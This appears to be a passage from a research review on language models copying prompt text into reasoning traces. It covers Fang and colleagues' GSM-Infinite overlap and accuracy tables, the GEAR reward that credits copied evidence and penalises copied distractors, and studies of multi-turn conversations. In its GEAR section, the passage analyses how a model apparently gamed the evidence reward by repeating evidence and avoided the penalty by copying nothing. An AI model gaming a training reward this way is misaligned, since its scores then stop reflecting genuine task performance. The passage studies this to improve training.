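Fang and colleagues tested seven models on GSM-Infinite, which hides the numbers for an arithmetic problem in a long text full of irrelevant numbers. With a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, the rate for three-token runs ranged from 20.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 43.7% (Qwen3.5-9B). The rate rose in all seven models as the prompt grew. Between about 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, it went from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude.

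Part of this rise could be due to chance, because a longer prompt contains more distinct three-token runs for a trace to match. Chance can't explain the results for ten-token runs, which rarely match by accident. At the longest setting, 52.7% of the ten-token runs in Qwen3.5-9B's traces also came from the prompt.

The researchers then compared overlap with accuracy. The table combines their results for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the longest prompts, using runs of ten tokens.

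| Overlap rate | Number of traces | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 208 | 55% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 721 | 64% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 105 | 11% |
| 0.6 or more | 16 | 0% |

Accuracy falls sharply above an overlap rate of 0.4, and the traces grow from about 21,000 tokens to as many as 58,000, but only 12% of traces have an overlap that high. In six of the seven groups of equally long problems, accuracy was higher with an overlap of 0.2 to 0.4 than with less. Moderate copying may well help a model keep track of the numbers it needs.

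Fang and colleagues therefore also looked at what the models copied. The program that generates GSM-Infinite problems records which passages contain the necessary numbers. The grounding ratio is a trace's overlap with those passages divided by its overlap with the rest of the prompt. If 12% of a trace's runs match those passages and 6% match the rest, the ratio is 2. Correct answers had higher ratios than wrong ones in six of the seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which copied so little that its ratio was almost uninformative.

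### A reward for evidence and a penalty for the rest

The researchers built this distinction into training, with a method called GEAR. The reward for a trace is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1 \times \text{Overlap}_3(\text{evidence}) - 0.3 \times \text{Overlap}_3(\text{distractors})$$

where *R*<sub>acc</sub> is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the distractors are all the irrelevant text. Runs that occur in both kinds of text don't count toward the penalty. A correct answer whose trace matches the evidence in 30% of its runs and the distractors in 10% earns 1.00. If the shares are 10% and 60%, it earns 0.83. A wrong answer can never earn more than 0.1.

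The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's average scores on four test sets with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens and on five with prompts of up to 128,000. None of these test sets was in the training data.

| Training | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 59.2 |
| Accuracy only | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| Accuracy and evidence reward | 73.4 | 61.9 |
| Accuracy and distractor penalty | 72.0 | |
| All three | 81.3 | 74.8 |

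Either overlap term by itself did worse than training for accuracy alone. Fang and colleagues explain that a model can earn the evidence reward by copying everything, evidence included. This doesn't quite fit their formula, because the overlap rate is the share of the trace that matches the evidence, so copying irrelevant text lowers it. Repeating the same evidence many times would raise the rate, and is probably closer to what happened. In a related model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the evidence reward increased the length of the traces on one test set from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens, while the overall overlap with the prompt rose by only about one percentage point.

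With the penalty alone, the easiest way for the model to avoid losing points is to copy nothing, so it also does less of the useful copying, even though the formula doesn't penalise evidence. Both overlap terms may also have more influence than their small weights suggest. Training compares eight traces for the same question, and when all eight answers are right or all are wrong, only these terms distinguish between the traces.

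GEAR requires knowing in advance which text is evidence. For ordinary documents, Fang and colleagues picked one to three passages, then had a language model write a question about them. Conversations would be harder to prepare, because an earlier turn can be irrelevant to one question and essential to the next.

### Copying as a symptom

A model may fall back on copying when it fails to keep track of the task. On this view, copying doesn't cause the failure, and a model that copied less would still fail to follow the task.

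*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the losses that Laban and Hayashi measured to misunderstandings between user and model. It proposes having a second model rewrite the user's messages as one explicit instruction, which reduced the losses considerably. But a clearer instruction would help under either explanation, since it also gives the assistant a reason to abandon its earlier answer.

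*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests the disputed point more directly, using conversations in which users withdraw or replace parts of a request. As outdated information increased, the models' average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384. Telling the models correctly what the final request was helped, but they still did worse than when they received the task in a single message. Not knowing what the user wanted therefore explains only part of the loss. Together with the maze experiment and the arithmetic test without earlier replies, this makes it hard to argue that old text in a conversation is harmless.

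The case that copying is a symptom of failure rather than its cause is much stronger for reasoning traces. Fang and colleagues found the same collapse in accuracy among problems that needed the same number of steps, so harder arithmetic doesn't explain it. But the numbers can be harder to find in one problem than in another with equally many steps, and a model that can't find them may keep copying until it reaches its length limit. Accuracy can also improve while copying barely changes. On Ruler, a set of search tasks in long texts, training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for accuracy alone raised its score from 81.4 to 93.1, while its overlap rate fell only from 36.9% to 35.7%. The full method lowered the overlap to 27.0% and raised the score to 96.2, but it also rewarded the model for using the evidence, so the gain can't be attributed to less copying alone.

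No one has yet run the most useful experiment, which would be to stop a model halfway through a trace, delete the irrelevant passages it has copied and let it continue. If the model then solved more problems than it did after deleting other text of the same length, the copied passages were doing harm. If it started copying again, it was probably already stuck on the problem.

### Copying into a trace and copying into an answer

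An overlap rate of 0.4 means something different in a trace than in a reply to a user. Copied text in a trace is working material, like the given numbers a person might write down before solving a long problem, so it isn't an error in itself. But when a dialogue model answers a question about clothes with the copied text "they both have black hair", that text is the answer, so copying the wrong words makes the answer wrong.

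Traces can go wrong in ways that short answers can't. On one Ruler task, Qwen had to find the three most frequent words in a long list of invented words. Before training, it used all 16,384 of its allowed tokens on a trace in which 97.6% of the runs came from the prompt, and it never gave an answer. After training for accuracy alone, it stopped copying the list but got stuck repeating one of the words. With GEAR, it answered correctly after 2,920 tokens.

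A model can also copy in two stages. It may copy a wrong number from the prompt into its reasoning trace and then from the trace into its answer, as in Liu's experiments with worked solutions. The rate of overlap between the prompt and the trace measures only the first stage.

The two kinds of copying may also have different origins. Dialogue models learned from reference answers that repeated the input, whereas training for accuracy has no reference trace to imitate and rewards any trace that ends in the right answer. Models trained for accuracy may have picked up the habit earlier, from ordinary text or from examples of written reasoning that quote the question, but Fang and colleagues didn't look for its source in the training data.
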